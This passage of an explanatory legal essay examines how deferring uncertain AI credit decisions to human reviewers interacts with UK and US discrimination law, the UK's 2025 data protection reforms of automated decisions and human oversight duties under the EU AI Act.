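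Sargeant and colleagues offer no experiment showing that reviewers would do so. They describe how a reviewer could go wrong in either direction. A loan officer who accepts an uncertain prediction may be repeating the program's bias if the prediction is high risk, or granting a loan the borrower cannot repay if it is low risk. Overruling a prediction of high risk can help an applicant with a thin credit file, but the paper cites the study of bail judges in which most overrides made decisions worse.

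They also concede that reviewers who are short of time or training may misread a warning as proof of unreliability, and that transparency can widen disparities. Their argument depends on well-calibrated confidence values, but values that are well calibrated overall may still be poorly calibrated for a minority. In the experiment on respiratory failure, clinicians made fewer correct decisions when they saw misleading scores than when the AI deferred, although the experiment did not test a warning.

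Selective friction is therefore reasonable to test, but a bank could not safely assume it satisfies the law. The bank could randomly assign flagged applications to reviewers who see the prediction or to reviewers who do not, then compare waiting times and mistakes for each group. Without such evidence, a claimant would also struggle to prove that friction was the less discriminatory alternative.

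### Separate thresholds for each group

In Britain, a bank that gives each group its own threshold to meet a formal criterion could turn a problem of indirect discrimination, which it can justify, into one of direct discrimination, which it usually cannot. If the threshold is 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, the bank treats a man and a woman who both score 0.85 differently because of their sex. Sargeant and colleagues warn that explicitly treating groups differently may be direct discrimination, even when the purpose is to make outcomes more equal.

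It is not obvious which of the two applicants is treated less favourably. The man waits for a loan officer, while the woman gets an immediate decision that may be wrong despite the model's high confidence. He has the stronger complaint if she is approved automatically, but she does if she is wrongly refused. The NHS rule on second reads for patients with black or brown skin raises the same difficulty, since their skin colour earns them an extra check but also makes them wait longer.

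A bank can avoid this difficulty by training the program with a fairness penalty instead. The source of the uncertainty may also matter in law. Sargeant and colleagues quote earlier work by Sargeant and a co-author, which argues that whoever builds a model is legally responsible for uncertainty from estimation and modelling, while uncertainty in the outcome itself is a genuine underlying risk. Thin credit files don't fit clearly into either category. More information about the applicants would reduce the uncertainty, but the bank may not have it, and Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that a better model would not make up for the missing information.

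### Decisions made without a person

Data protection law also affects which cases a program may decide alone. Sargeant and colleagues rely on Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which prohibited solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless legislation authorised them, a contract made them necessary or the person explicitly consented. They worry that staff might approve the program's confident predictions without real scrutiny, which could make those decisions solely automated and therefore unlawful.

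That account is now out of date because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025 (RPC, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update*), shortly before the paper appeared, but the new articles did not fully take effect until 5 February 2026. They do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance.

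Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Such decisions are now generally lawful, even when they have significant effects, provided that the organisation has safeguards to tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A bank that uses income and repayment history can therefore let its program decide the high-confidence cases without relying on one of the old exceptions.

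Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as data on race, religion or health. A program may not make a significant decision alone if it uses such data even in part, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a narrow public-interest condition. This is another obstacle to setting separate thresholds by race, because a bank that did so would use sensitive data in every automated decision. Sex is not in this category. These rules could also affect medical systems that discharge patients automatically, because they use health data.

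The safeguards do more for applicants whom the program confidently but wrongly refuses than for applicants who wait. An applicant wrongly refused with a confidence of 0.97 can ask for a person to intervene, but must first suspect a mistake and then make the request. An applicant who waits ten days in a queue does not get these safeguards if a loan officer then makes a genuine decision, because that decision is not solely automated. The applicant might argue that the deferral was itself an automated decision with a significant effect. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not settle that point, but it lets ministers specify which kinds of decision count as significant and what counts as meaningful human involvement.

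Selective friction could still produce solely automated decisions if loan officers simply accept every flagged prediction. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their reasons, and that the bank log each confidence score, whether it triggered a review and whether the reviewer agreed with the program. These logs, combined with data on applicants' characteristics, would also provide much of the evidence needed to decide a discrimination claim.

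### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program's output.

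Deferring uncertain cases could be part of the oversight Article 14 requires, but it would not be enough, because overseers must be able to override the system in any situation, including when its confidence is high. The article does not limit waiting times or require equal deferral rates.

These duties do not yet apply to credit systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. They are now due to apply to credit and the other uses on the same list from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

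The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also makes it easier to find out whether deferral is unequal. Companies that build or use AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A bank that uses a high-risk system built by another company is allowed, but not required, to process data in this way, so it could leave its deferral rates by ethnicity unmeasured without breaching this provision.

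### Disparate impact in American lending

American law uses the term "disparate impact" for roughly what British law calls indirect discrimination. For decades, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A borrower could have used this test to challenge a confidence threshold that, without adequate justification, sent far more applicants of one race to manual review.

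The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026, with effect from 21 July 2026. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act's text does not authorise disparate-impact claims and that the earlier regulation relied instead on congressional committee reports. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race or sex, so separate thresholds would remain legally risky.

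Courts have not yet decided whether the CFPB is right, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact under this Act. Fair-housing and community groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

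Mortgage applicants may also be able to bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Act in 2015. People seeking car loans or credit cards have no equivalent ruling to rely on, even if the lender's program defers applicants just as unequally by race.
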